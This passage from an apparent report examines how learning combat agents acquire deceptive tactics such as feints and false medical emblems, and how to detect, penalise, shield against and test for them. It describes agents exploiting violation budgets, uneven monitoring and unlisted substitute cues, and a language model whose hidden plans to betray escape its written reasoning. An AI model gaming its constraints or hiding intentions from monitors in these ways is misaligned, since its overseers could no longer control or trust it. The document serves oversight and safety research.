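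Averages can also hide a bluff. In Kuhn poker, when the first player bluffs against a second player who holds the 2, the probability the second player assigns to the first player's actual card falls from 50% to 25%, a loss of one bit. If the first player holds the 3, the same bet raises that probability from 50% to 75%, a gain of about 0.6 bits. Three bets in four come from a 3, so the average is a small gain. Reviewers should therefore calculate the loss separately for each true state, here for each card.

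Evaluators can sometimes ask the opponent directly what it believes. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes MafiaScope, a tool for Mafia, a party game with secret roles. After every public statement, the tool asks a copy of each language-model player what that player believes about the others' roles. The answers never enter the game, so the questions can't influence play.

An opponent's actions can also reveal its beliefs. Mareddy and Maity (2025), in *Learning Deceptive Strategies in Adversarial Settings*, trained a robber to escape through one of several exits while a police supervisor sent reinforcements to the exit that seemed most likely. Units at the wrong exits suggest the supervisor was misled, but an unsure supervisor may also spread units around as a precaution. The deception was designed, because the reward penalised the robber when police gathered at the true exit.

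### Published measures and what they capture

The hidden-role game in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* is called "Rescue the General". In its main scenario, four blue soldiers must drag a general to the edge of the map, a red soldier must find and shoot the general, and a green lumberjack collects wood. Only red can see which team the others belong to. The developers gave some red players a bonus of −log ρ for each action, where

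ρ = (probability of the action for red's true role) / (average probability of the action over all roles)

The average weights each role by the observer's prior probability for it. By Bayes' rule, ρ is then the observer's new probability for the true role divided by the old one. In the north–south example, ρ is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so with base-2 logarithms the bonus is the same 2.3 bits. Red can't observe the blue players' beliefs directly, so it learned to predict what they would infer.

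This bonus, which measures how much red misleads blue, had some effect. By the end of training, blue players gave other players' true roles an average probability of 0.617 when red received the bonus and 0.707 when it didn't, a difference of about 0.2 bits. A blue player who went only by the number of players on each team would have given them 0.659, so *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* concludes that the deceived players did worse than if they had watched nothing. The evidence for this is weak, because each group had only four training runs and both results are within their margins of error (±0.08 and ±0.07) of 0.659. Red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21 with the bonus, but it still usually lost (a defeat scores −10).

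The results for players who received no bonus are more useful to reviewers. The researchers calculated the bonus for these players anyway and used it to detect deception that the bonus had not encouraged. Red players without the bonus did not learn to deceive, but green players unexpectedly did. The researchers suspect that red was pretending to be green, so green had to hide its own role to survive blue's hostility. They did not report testing this explanation.

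Such a detector's performance depends on how accurately it estimates what others believe. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) trains agents to influence opponents' beliefs, and reports that the method became sensitive to the quality of its learned estimates in richer hidden-role games.

Shymanski, Nivison and Sen (2026), in *Surrogate-Augmented Deception in Reinforcement Learning (SAD-RL)*, measure something else. The work comes from the University of Tulsa and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. After each episode, a small decision tree called a surrogate learns to predict the agent's actions from part of the record, and the researchers test it on another part. They then change the final reward to

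(1 − λ) · R + λ · (1 − 2A)

and multiply it by the time left, to reward speed. R is the result of the task, A is the surrogate's accuracy between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much it pays to be hard to predict.

The researchers tried this in a grid world, where an opponent places obstacles in the agent's way, and in a chase where a "minnow" must get past a "shark". Values of λ between 0.5 and 0.8 gave the best balance between success and unpredictability, and higher values made the agents erratic. When the researchers added noise to an ordinary minnow until its actions were as random as those of the λ = 0.5 minnow, the noisy minnow was still easier to predict, so randomness doesn't explain the λ = 0.5 minnow's unpredictability.

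Shymanski and colleagues call this deception, but they measured only opacity, or how poorly the surrogate predicts the agent's next action. A wrong prediction by the surrogate doesn't mean that the opponent believes something false. One trained minnow swims towards the shark and then curves away, which the paper compares to baiting. But the shark steers at the minnow's current position, so it has no expectations about where the minnow will go next that baiting could exploit. The measure could also miss real deception. An agent that always feints south in the same way could be very easy to predict step by step and still fool every enemy who meets it for the first time.

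By contrast, *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) measures a false belief. Its simulated adversary infers goals from behaviour, and the deception succeeds when the adversary rates a decoy as more likely than the real agent to be real. The paper repeats one of its tests with three versions of this adversary, which is also good practice for reviewers.

*Feint Behaviors and Strategies* (Liu and Peng, 2024) formalises feints by dividing an attack, such as a punch, into reaching out, making contact and pulling back. It builds each feint from parts of the outward and return movements and follows it with a real attack. In simulated boxing matches, one against one and three against three, players with these feints earned clearly higher rewards under four learning algorithms, and the researchers reported more varied play. The researchers supplied the feint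 templates, so the agents did not discover this deception on their own. They also did not measure opacity or whether the feints gave opponents false expectations. The extra reward could partly come from the additional planning that selects the feint and the follow-up together.

With their definition, reviewers can still search for an attack that starts, stops short and leads quickly to another. That search would also find attacks the agent abandoned for good reasons, and it would miss a feint like the Scout's chase in Stratego, which contains no unfinished attack.

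### Testing what sustains the behaviour

An observer model can show that a move misleads, but not that the agent makes the move for that reason. For example, a force that seems to feint south may be going there for fuel. To test the cause, researchers can hide the suspected feint from the opponent or train the agent against an opponent who ignores it. If the behaviour fades, it depended on its effect on the opponent.

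*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) gives a very small example. A player who is strong 90% of the time chooses to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees the choice decides whether to attack. The player earns 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for the action that suits its type, which for a weak player is retreating. The opponent attacks only players who retreat. A weak player therefore earns 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so it learns to defend as if it were strong. The researchers then cut the link between the player's action and the opponent's decision during training. Defending no longer prevented an attack, so the weak player learned to retreat.

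A quick test in a combat simulator can show whether a feint's success depends on the opponent seeing it. Suppose the agent feints south in 40% of its games and wins 60% of those. Reviewers rerun these games with the same random numbers but remove the southern force from the opponent's sensor picture. If the agent now wins only 45%, the feint was helping it win because the opponent saw it. The agent will keep feinting in the reruns because it has no information that the opponent's view has changed.

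The slow version is to continue training two copies of the agent, one against an opponent who ignores the small southern force and the other, for just as long, against the usual opponent. If the first copy's feints fall to 3% of games while the second's stay near 40%, the opponent's reaction was sustaining the tactic. Without the second copy, reviewers couldn't rule out that the feints would have faded anyway, as bluffs do when self-play cycles through strategies. The modified opponent also has to ignore only that small force. If it ignored everything in the south, it would invite a real attack there, and the feints would disappear because the agent had found a better tactic.

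A suspected feint that fades in this test isn't necessarily deceptive, because honest signals also work through their effect on others. In a second game by Sahbane and colleagues, a player can score only by influencing the other player's guess, truthfully or not. When the researchers cut the link in that game, the player learned nothing. Reviewers therefore need evidence both that the observer's estimate moved away from the truth and that the effect on the opponent sustains the behaviour.

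The test can also miss deception, because an agent may have several reasons for one move. If the southern force also ends up on a useful hill, the agent may keep sending it there after the opponent stops reacting. Ward and colleagues extend their definition of intention to cover such cases. Their example is a donor who gives to charity to help people, impress friends and get a tax deduction, but wouldn't give for any one of these reasons alone. Reviewers can remove the benefits one at a time and then together.

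Chance can also confuse the result. Ward and colleagues imagine a spy whose signals lure submarines into minefields. If a signal never arrives and a submarine enters the minefield anyway, the spy did not intentionally cause it. Reviewers should likewise leave out any game in which the enemy looked the wrong way but its sensors had never picked up the feint.

### Reading a tactic from inside the network

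A feint is hard to distinguish from a change of plan by behaviour alone. An agent may go south meaning to attack there, then detect a gap in the north and change its plan. The observer loses the same 2.3 bits as with a feint. Cicero's broken promises in Diplomacy raised the same problem. Reviewers could tell the two apart if they could read the agent's plan while it was still moving south.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether and from which direction the agent would next step there, and another predicted whether and in which direction a box would next be pushed off it.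 The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board, so the network's activity must have held information about the plan in a form that a simple classifier could read. The researchers could also alter this activity to make the agent form and carry out a different plan, which shows that the plan affects what the agent does.

A probe for "attacks from the north" might work in the same way on a combat agent. If the probe gave a high probability for north while the units were moving south, a change of plan would be an unlikely explanation for the movement. But Sokoban has no opponent and no hidden information, and the network's layout matched the board square by square, which made the plan easier to find.

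Studies of poker and other strategic games have probed for beliefs rather than plans. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) probed a network trained on poker for the rank of a hand and its chance of winning. Reviewers need both this information and the bet itself to recognise a bluff. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used simple probes on language models and reports gaps between what the models observe, believe and do. A probe may therefore find a belief that has no influence on the action, so it matters to test for that influence with interventions like those of Bush and colleagues.

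The most direct recent result on betrayal concerns a language model. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it chose an action after promising to cooperate. Within a single persona, this activity reflected whether the model intended to keep its promise, but its private written reasoning did not. A classifier that used the words of this reasoning scored 0.50 (margin 0.36 to 0.65), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Reviewers of a language-model agent should therefore not assume that its written reasoning will reveal a planned betrayal.

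*AgentDecept* (2026) cites tests in which the performance of lie detectors varied with the setting and the type of lie, and warns against treating a probe's score as direct access to a model's beliefs. None of these studies decodes a feint from an agent that learned to fight through self-play. For now, a probe is useful for investigating a suspicious manoeuvre that reviewers have already found, but it can't reliably certify that an agent has none.

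### False alarms and misses

Because feints are rare, even a good detector will mostly flag sequences that aren't feints. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recorded sequences are feints, and the observer model flags 90% of the feints and 5% of everything else. It flags 90 feints and 495 other sequences, so only about 15% of the flags are correct. The quick version of the causal test can remove many of the false flags before anyone watches a replay.

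An observer weaker than the real enemy causes errors in both directions. It may fall for a crude decoy that a trained radar operator would recognise, causing a false alarm. It may also miss a subtle signal that would mislead a more attentive enemy, so the deception goes undetected. Weak observers are common. *Confident at the moment of action* describes a test with the party game Werewolf in which language models playing werewolves made deceptive statements on 31% of turns, but the other players' overall accuracy in detecting deception was only about 52%. Reviewers should use several observers, including one with the best sensors the enemy might have.

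Some tactics appear only against strong opponents. An agent that can beat a scripted enemy by advancing straight at it has no need to feint, so a thousand games against that enemy may contain nothing suspicious. The recorded games should include the strongest opponents available, ideally some trained to beat this agent. Reviewers also need many games to find rare tactics. If a tactic occurs in one game in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 games will miss it about 37% of the time, and reviewers need about 3,000 games for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Scenarios where deception gives the agent an advantage can make a rare tactic more common.

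### Labelling the result

Officers should watch the replays before they see the observer model's figures, because a graph that shows the enemy's estimate collapsing would make almost any detour look like a feint. They should also watch some sequences that the software did not flag, so that they can estimate how many feints it missed. For each sequence, they should write down what the enemy was led to expect and whether a human commander might have made the same move for another reason.

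Lawyers then need to know whether the enemy was mistaken about the location of an attack or about someone's legal protection, which neither the loss in bits nor the causal test can distinguish. In the checkpoint example, suppose the guards give an unknown vehicle a 50% chance of being a real ambulance, and 95% once it shows the medical marker. If the vehicle is armed, their probability for the truth has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05, a loss of about 3.3 bits. A very effective feint could cause the same loss. The causal test would also give the same result for both, because hiding the marker from the guards would remove its advantage, just as hiding the southern force removes the feint's. To tell the two apart, reviewers have to rerun the encounter with the guards' legal restraint switched off and check the vehicle against the register of genuine ambulances.

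## Building the limits into training and operation

When reviewers find that an agent fakes a medical marker, its developers have to stop it, ideally without pushing it towards another trick with the same effect. They can remove the option, penalise it, limit how often the agent uses it, train the agent on examples of what it may not imitate, block the action just before it is carried out, or make the agent ask a person first. The marker raises the checkpoint vehicle's chance of getting through from 30% to 95%, so every method has to deal with an advantage of 65 percentage points.

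### Removing the action

If "display medical marker" is on the agent's action list, developers can delete it or add a mask that sets its probability to zero. The agent then can't choose the marker, however much it would gain from it, because training only compares available actions. Hardware can make the limit firmer, since a vehicle without a changeable sign can't show a false one even after a software error. If the vehicle sometimes serves as a real ambulance, a medical officer can control the sign.

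Before training starts, developers should remove the agent's ability to display the protective marker. An agent that trained with the marker will have learned to drive right up to the guards, because the marker protected it there. If developers remove the marker only on delivery, the agent may still drive right up to the guards and do worse than one that learned to approach unmarked.

This method can't prevent feigned surrender, which consists of ordinary moves that a robot needs for other purposes.

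### Penalties

A penalty leaves the marker available but subtracts points for using it. Suppose the software records a false marker with probability q and then subtracts c points, whether or not the vehicle gets through. Showing the marker is worth 0.95 − qc on average and driving up unmarked is worth 0.30, so the agent learns to prefer the unmarked approach only if

qc > 0.65

A penalty of 0.7 is enough if the software records every false marker, but it must exceed 1.3 if the software records only half of them. A simulator can easily record every marker on its list, though it may miss conduct that needs interpretation. An agent that keeps learning in the field depends on whatever its sensors log.

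The reward for getting through matters just as much, and it includes everything the agent can earn afterwards. Suppose the developers set a penalty of 2 and the software records half of all false markers. The expected penalty is then 1, which exceeds the marker's advantage of 0.65. Later they add a reward of 1 for reaching a fuel depot just beyond the checkpoint. Getting through is now worth 2, so the marker's advantage doubles to 1.3 and the agent goes back to using it, although the penalty hasn't changed. If getting through were worth 10, the penalty would have to exceed 13. Removing the action avoids this calculation because the agent can't choose an action it doesn't have, whatever the reward.

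Average recording rates can also mislead developers. Suppose the software records 90% of false markers by day and 10% at night, and half the crossings happen at night. The average is still 50%, so a penalty of 2 looks sufficient. But the expected penalty is 1.8 by day and 0.2 at night. An agent that can tell day from night will learn to drive up unmarked by day and use the false marker at night.

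Even a large enough penalty may work slowly. With a penalty of 1.4 and a recording rate of 50%, the unmarked approach is better by only 0.05. Under the earlier update rule with a step size of 1, an agent that starts out using the marker 50% of the time needs about 59 updates to reduce its use to 5%. When using the marker increased the reward, the agent took five updates to reach 96%.

### A budget for violations

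Constrained learning spares developers from guessing the size of the penalty. They set a budget d for violations, and training looks for the policy that does the following:

maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

while the expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … is at most d

The first line is the usual objective. In the second, c is 1 at any step where the agent breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. *Constrained Policy Optimization*, a 2017 paper by Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel, showed how to train neural-network policies this way while staying close to the budget at each update. Another common method is to raise the penalty for violations when they exceed the budget and lower it when they fall below. At the checkpoint, with full recording, that penalty would settle at about 0.65. If the reward for getting through rose to 10, the penalty would automatically rise to about 6.5, so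 the limit would still hold.

A budget suits behavior that is acceptable in moderation, such as using up decoys. It works poorly for an absolute ban because the agent gains by using the whole budget. If the budget d allows one false marker per 100 crossings, the best policy shows them at exactly that rate and gets through 30.65% of the time instead of 30%. Over 500 crossings, it shows five false markers on average and has a 99% chance of showing at least one.

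The agent also learns to use its allowed violations where they help it most. Suppose one checkpoint in 100 is so well guarded that an unmarked vehicle almost never gets through. The agent can show a false marker at all of these checkpoints and no others, and still meet the 1% limit. Discounting creates another loophole because later violations count for less. With γ at 0.99, an agent could commit almost three violations after 100 steps in place of one at the start.

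Setting d to zero would match the law, since an expected count of zero means no violations. But training estimates the count from samples, which can miss rare violations. A policy that shows a false marker once in 10,000 crossings will show none in about 90% of batches of 1,000. The usual kind of network also gives every available action a probability above zero. Developers who want no violations should therefore remove the action from the set available to the policy.

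### Limits learned from examples

For their cyber defence agent, which might learn to pose as the Red Cross, Kwik and Wiese suggest another method in Articles of War. The agent would also learn from labelled examples (supervised learning) which domains, signs and internet addresses it may not imitate, but would remain free to invent other decoys. Kwik and Wiese acknowledge that this is technically difficult, partly because the agent has so many possible actions and observations.

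A detector trained on examples might recognise a fake aid agency that nobody had thought to put on a fixed list. But it can't guarantee the right result in any particular case, and an agent that searches for the best decoy will tend to find its mistakes. Suppose the agent can generate 2,000 fake identities, of which 100 imitate protected organisations, and the detector catches 98 of those. The remaining two still deter attackers better than ordinary decoys do, so training will favour them, and the detector may prevent hardly any misuse. Training an agent against the detector can also make the detector less effective, because the agent may learn to evade it instead of giving up the deception.

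A safer version replaces the list of forbidden identities with a list of those that lawyers have approved, such as the force's own older servers, and the agent may imitate only these. This gives up some of the inventiveness that makes a learning agent attractive.

### Shields and governors

A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks any that would break a stated rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, credits the idea to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, a 2018 paper by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues. When the action is a number, such as a steering angle, the shield can replace a forbidden value with a permitted one instead of blocking the action.

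Researchers in military robotics had a similar idea earlier. Nallur describes rule-based "governors", which approve or reject a machine's plans. A 2006 version used formal logic and struggled to guarantee anything when situations and rules conflicted even slightly. In 2008 Ronald Arkin proposed a design for armed robots meant to obey the laws of war. It combined a governor with a way to constrain the robot's behaviour as it forms and an "adaptor" that turns unethical actions into ethical ones. But the design did not specify how the robot should decide whether an action is permissible. Nallur thinks no known governor could judge whether an attack is proportionate, meaning that its military purpose justifies the expected harm.

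The emblem rule avoids that problem because the shield only has to check whether the vehicle is on the register of genuine ambulances. The attack rule is more demanding because the shield must keep a record of when any member of the team last showed a false cue. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, defines shields that keep this kind of record and must hold even when an adversary can choose the worst case within an uncertain model of the world.

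*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out that shields make decisions safe only within the model they assume, and that absolute safety is often unattainable. Developers then have to accept some risk, and small risks add up. A shield that permits any action with a risk of up to 1% could let an agent take 50 actions in a row at 1% risk each, for a total risk of about 39%. These limits matter much more for feigned surrender, where the shield relies on an estimate of how the enemy will interpret the robot's behaviour, than for misuse of the emblem, where displaying the sign is itself the violation.

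*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shields in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava, gaining 1 for reaching the goal and losing 1 for sliding into the lava. The shield calculated the risk of every action in every position, with a safety threshold of 1% in one version and 0.1% in another. Both shielded agents reached a high reward early and had few accidents. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it slid into the lava throughout training despite the penalty. In the other world, an adversary tried to catch the agent. A shield with a threshold of zero protected one agent, while an unshielded agent never learned to escape and its reward stayed low.

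These results show that a shield needn't slow learning, but the agent benefits from avoiding lava, whereas at the checkpoint the forbidden action earns the most reward. Unless the agent found a better lawful approach, a perfect shield, or any other method that worked, would reduce the vehicle's success rate from 95% to 30%.

Shields also affect what an agent learns. If the agent proposes displaying the marker and the shield makes it drive up unmarked, the result is evidence only about driving up unmarked. The textbook therefore recommends that the agent learn from the action it actually carried out. But an agent that has always had a shield never learns to avoid the marker and may go on proposing it. If the shield fails in the field, the agent may well display the marker.

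A recovery policy can help when something has already gone wrong. It is a second policy that takes over when the first is about to enter an unsafe state. For example, if a faulty transponder starts sending a medical code, the recovery policy could switch off the transponder, stop the vehicle and hold fire.

### Human approval

The agent can also ask an officer before taking any action on a list of sensitive ones. This works well for lawful ruses that need judgement, such as making a vehicle smoke to feign damage and escape. An officer may know that the enemy is searching for wounded soldiers nearby and would mistake the vehicle for a casualty.

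Requiring an officer's approval works less well for the emblem rule, because permission can't make a false red cross lawful. If the officer knows the marker is false and expects an attack to follow, approving it may even provide the intent that perfidy requires. An officer can usefully confirm that a vehicle is a genuine ambulance, but should not be able to approve a false one.

Approval also takes time. Nallur warns that adding people to the loop may not scale when many automated systems interact. If a cyber defence agent proposes 600 decoys an hour, a single officer has six seconds to review each. The officer can read a label such as "web server, variant 41" in that time, but is unlikely to notice that the page resembles the Red Cross's. The request should therefore show what the enemy would see. The agent also needs a default for when it loses contact, which should be to refuse anything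 involving a protected cue.

### When the agent finds a substitute

The six methods respond differently when the prize grows or when the agent comes across a cue that nobody listed.

| Method | Getting through becomes worth 10 instead of 1 | The agent finds an unlisted cue |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the action | Still holds | No effect |
| Penalty | Fails unless the penalty grows too | No effect |
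| Violation budget | Holds at the same number of violations | No effect, because nobody counts them |
| Learned limits | The agent gains more from any gap | May work if the cue resembles the examples |
| Shield with a list | Still holds | No effect |
| Human approval | Holds if the officer still refuses | Works only if the agent asks and the officer sees the problem |

To see how substitution happens, suppose the vehicle has two further options. It can send a false medical transponder code, which gets it through 90% of the time, or follow close behind a genuine ambulance, which works 80% of the time. Developers remove the painted marker and retrain the agent, which starts out equally likely to choose each remaining option. After five updates with a step size of 1, the agent uses the transponder code in about 60% of crossings, follows an ambulance in 37%, and drives up openly in 3%. If the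 developers also remove the transponder code and repeat the training, the agent follows an ambulance 92% of the time.

Following an ambulance involves no false sign, so the emblem rule doesn't cover it, but the Protocol separately forbids using medical units to shield military targets. Developers who add cues to a list one at a time may keep discovering such tricks as long as the agent benefits from the guards' obedience to the law.

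Developers could instead remove the incentive to use protected cues by scoring every training run with the simulated guards' legal restraint switched off, as in the earlier test. Against guards who spare nobody, the marker, the transponder code and the ambulance would each get the vehicle through about 30% of the time, the same as driving up openly. The agent would then have no reason to prefer any of these cues, listed or not.

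Removing the advantage of unlawful cues would not give the agent a reason to avoid them. With four equally good options, three of them unlawful, an agent that started out choosing at random would go on using an unlawful one in 75% of crossings. But with no advantage to outweigh, even a small penalty is enough to discourage the listed cues, which can also be left out of the action list. An unlisted cue might still turn up by chance, but training would no longer favour it. The method requires a simulated guard whose restraint can be switched off cleanly, and the agent must not go on learning from real guards after delivery. Nobody appears to have tried it on a combat agent.

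### Banning too much

A ban on all misleading behaviour would stop feints and other lawful ruses as well as the false ambulance. Developers worried about substitutes might impose such a ban by, for example, penalising the agent whenever an observer model's estimates become less accurate. The enemy could then safely believe what it saw, because the force would be as predictable as a Kuhn poker player who never bluffs.

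A broad ban also increases the agent's incentive to use the unlawful trick. Suppose two roads lead past the checkpoint and the guards can concentrate on only one. An unmarked vehicle gets through 50% of the time on the neglected road and 10% of the time on the watched one. If the guards have to guess, it gets through 30% of the time overall, as before. If the ban forces the agent to make its choice of road obvious, the guards always choose correctly and the vehicle gets through only 10% of the time. If the agent can use a lawful feint that sends the guards to the wrong road 70% of the time, the vehicle gets through 38% of the time. The marker works 95% of the time on either road, so using it improves the agent's chances by 85 percentage points under the ban, compared with 57 when the feint is allowed.

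| Unmarked approach | Gets through | Advantage of the false marker | Penalty needed if half of false markers are recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly, because of a ban on all misleading behaviour | 10% | 0.85 | More than 1.70 |
| With the guards guessing | 30% | 0.65 | More than 1.30 |
| After a lawful feint | 38% | 0.57 | More than 1.14 |

The 70% figure would fall as the guards got used to the feint, so the last row is probably optimistic. Even so, an agent that is good at lawful deception has less to gain from the unlawful kind, which gives developers a practical as well as a legal reason to keep their bans narrow.

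### A protective sign that others can check

The other side can also make false signs less useful by checking them. Since 2020, the ICRC has been working on a sign for computer systems that attackers could verify. According to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, the organization settled on a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem, or ADEM, after nearly four years of consultations. ADEM uses chains of certificates, like those behind the padlock in a web browser. The ICRC's *Towards a 'digital emblem'* (2022) describes two alternatives, a special label in a system's domain name and a code inside its internet address.

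Linker, Jackson and Basin (2023), in *An Authenticated Digital EMblem*, set out an early specification, which works roughly as follows:

1. A hospital publishes an emblem, a short statement that a certain network address is protected. The emblem has an expiry date, and the hospital signs it with a secret digital key.
2. An authority, such as a government, signs an endorsement. This confirms that the key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems. It can also limit which addresses the emblems cover and for how long.
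3. A military unit that is considering an attack checks the signatures, dates and limits. It then decides whether it trusts the authority.

Copying a hospital's emblem to another server achieves nothing, because the emblem contains the hospital's address. The organisations must also link their main keys to public logs, so they can't later deny having used them.

The unit must be able to check for an emblem in secret. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) explains that a hospital or an impostor could otherwise use the emblem as an alarm for an imminent attack. The paper also requires that owners be able to remove an emblem if it attracts attackers, and that the system allow for stolen keys. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) presents a working prototype and security proofs for technology meant to support such emblems.

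Kwik and Wiese think that cyber defence agents are "extremely unlikely" to fake a certificate-based sign. This seems right for an agent without a valid key. But military medical services are entitled to use the emblem, and their keys may be stored on the network the agent defends. An agent that could access one of these keys might use it to sign an emblem for a command server. The agent should therefore have no more access to the keys than to the register of ambulances.

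A government could also deliberately endorse a false emblem. The ICRC wants the system to be decentralised, and *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (D'Cunha and Vignati, 2026) explains that no international body will authorise individual uses. An attacker may therefore have to rely on a certificate from the enemy's own government. The public logs would help prove abuse afterwards but would not prevent it.

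### Where the digital emblem stands

Kwik and Wiese mention a test of ADEM at an exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre, and slides in *Crossed Swords and AI* (2025), from the reserve officers' association CIOR, list the emblem among the innovations in the centre's exercises. On 9 July 2026 the ICRC presented a prototype in Geneva. According to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* (2026), several national Red Cross societies had already tested it, but testing and refinement will take several more years. Swissinfo doesn't report the results of those tests, so we can't tell from them whether attackers would respect the emblem.

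The digital emblem has no legal standing yet. At the July launch, the ICRC's director-general said that no recognised digital emblem exists (La Télé, *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique*, 2026), and it is still undecided who will certify its users. States could add it to an annex of Additional Protocol I, as they did in the 1970s with a flashing blue light for medical aircraft, or negotiate a new protocol, which would take longer. An ICRC official told Swissinfo that the rules on misusing emblems would then apply fully to the digital version.

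Technical standards for the digital emblem are also at an early stage. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet standards body, has to produce requirements, an architecture and a protocol, strictly in that order. Its charter planned a final call for comments on the requirements for November 2025, but the group published another draft of them in July 2026. Rosenberg (2026) sketches the architecture in *DIEM Architectural Considerations* but calls the sketch "not a formal proposal of any kind". A related technical report from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*, has a target date of January 2028. Developers of cyber agents can add the digital emblem to their list of protected cues before these standards are finished.

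ADEM protects computer systems, so the checkpoint vehicle would need something different. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes a physical sign that autonomous weapons could read by radar, possibly with a digital certificate. A standard certificate, though small for a modern radio link, is large for this kind of sign, and every weapon would need suitable sensors and software. The paper also warns that a sign which automatically stops weapons could invite misuse, whereas a person who saw a red cross could probably tell whether the facility was genuine. A vehicle might also record and replay a real ambulance's signal, unless the signal were tied to a time and place.

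A sign that guards could verify would stop an agent without a key from gaining anything by painting a red cross on its vehicle, but only if every genuine ambulance carried the sign. The law protects ambulances with or without it. Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* makes a similar point about the digital emblem, which creates no new legal protection. As long as some genuine ambulances have only a painted cross, guards can't treat a painted cross as false, and the agent can still benefit from copying it.

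## Testing and proving that the limits hold

Developers who have removed the false medical marker, penalised it or blocked it with a shield still need evidence that their vehicle won't misuse a protected cue. They can run the vehicle many times and count violations, or try to prove that certain violations are impossible. Testing covers the whole system but only in the situations that come up, while a proof covers every situation in a model that leaves a lot out.

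### Scenarios that tempt the agent

None of the military simulations described earlier is reported to include ambulances, surrenders or protected signals. An agent could fight a million times in a simulator that lacks them without committing a violation, but this would be no evidence of how it would use a red cross emblem if one were available.

A useful test lets the agent gain by misusing a protected cue, such as a red cross, but also lets it complete the mission lawfully. If the agent misuses the cue, it didn't do so because it had no alternative, and if it takes the lawful route, it has shown competence as well as restraint. According to Nallur, builders of ethical machines have tended to test them on moral dilemmas. Those are less suitable here because people disagree about the right answer, whereas displaying a false red cross is always wrong.

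If developers have deleted the marker from the action list, the agent will pass a test about markers automatically. The scenario should therefore include substitutes, such as a genuine ambulance to follow. Testers can then vary the conditions:

| What varies | Settings | Failure it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| What lies beyond the checkpoint | Nothing, a fuel depot or a headquarters | A penalty that is too small for a bigger prize |
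| Guards | Trust markers, check them or ignore them | An agent that cheats only where cheating works |
| Sensor noise | None, moderate or heavy | A shield that loses track of whether the marker is showing |
| Teammates | None, or a second armed vehicle | One vehicle shows the marker and the other attacks |

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar DARPA-funded test that used bystanders instead of emblems. A simulated drone had to find and report military targets such as a mobile radar. The researchers generated 215 versions of the mission, varying the direction of approach, the concealment, and the number and closeness of civilians. The drone recognised objects well and usually accomplished its mission, but it often marked targets near civilians when it should have held off, even in easy versions. The researchers conclude that it should not operate where civilians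 are likely to be. Their simulator can also replace the drone's camera with perfect detections, which helps testers tell whether a drone overlooked a civilian or saw one and marked the target anyway.

Their scoring is less suitable for an absolute ban. The score for a run is the difficulty of the easiest check that the agent passed. In their worked example, failing the easiest check raises the score from 30 to 50, and only a separate confidence figure falls, from 100% to about 67%. For the emblem rule, testers should count violations instead.

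Testers should count violations over the whole run, because a vehicle can display a forbidden marker and take it down before the run ends. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) scores language-model agents this way, using the full record of tasks in which success conflicts with the rules.

The record should also include actions that the agent proposed and the shield blocked. Suppose the shield fails in 1 of every 1,000 crossings, regardless of what the agent proposes. If the agent proposes the marker 96% of the time, about one crossing in 1,000 ends in a violation. If it proposes the marker only 1% of the time, the rate falls to one in 100,000.

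An agent that never leaves its base would pass all of these tests, so some scenarios should require a lawful ruse. In a scenario Lewis and Miller used, an agent has to deliver an asset while a pirate tries to reach the destination first. The pirate soon works out where an honest agent is going, and the two race for it. A deceptive agent first heads for a fake destination to draw the pirate there, then delivers the asset safely. A military version could use a supply convoy with several possible depots. If an agent avoids every false emblem but can't mislead the pursuer, its developers have probably banned too much.

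### What a clean record is worth

If runs are independent and each has the same probability p of a violation, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so testers who see no violations in n runs can put a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n on the rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule for n above 30 to surgeons who reported operations without complications.

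Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean runs. Even with that bound, a fleet that makes 10,000 engagements a day could average one violation a day. Lowering the bound to one violation a year would take about 11 million clean runs. Self-driving cars present the same problem. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Simulated runs are much cheaper than miles on a road, so 11 million may be practical in a fast simulator.

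A single violation raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so testers need roughly 47,000 runs in total to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000. If the developers respond by retraining the agent, the count starts again from zero.

The bound also applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test. The table above allows 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations. If testers divide 30,000 runs equally, each combination gets about 555, so the bound for any one of them is only about 1 in 185.

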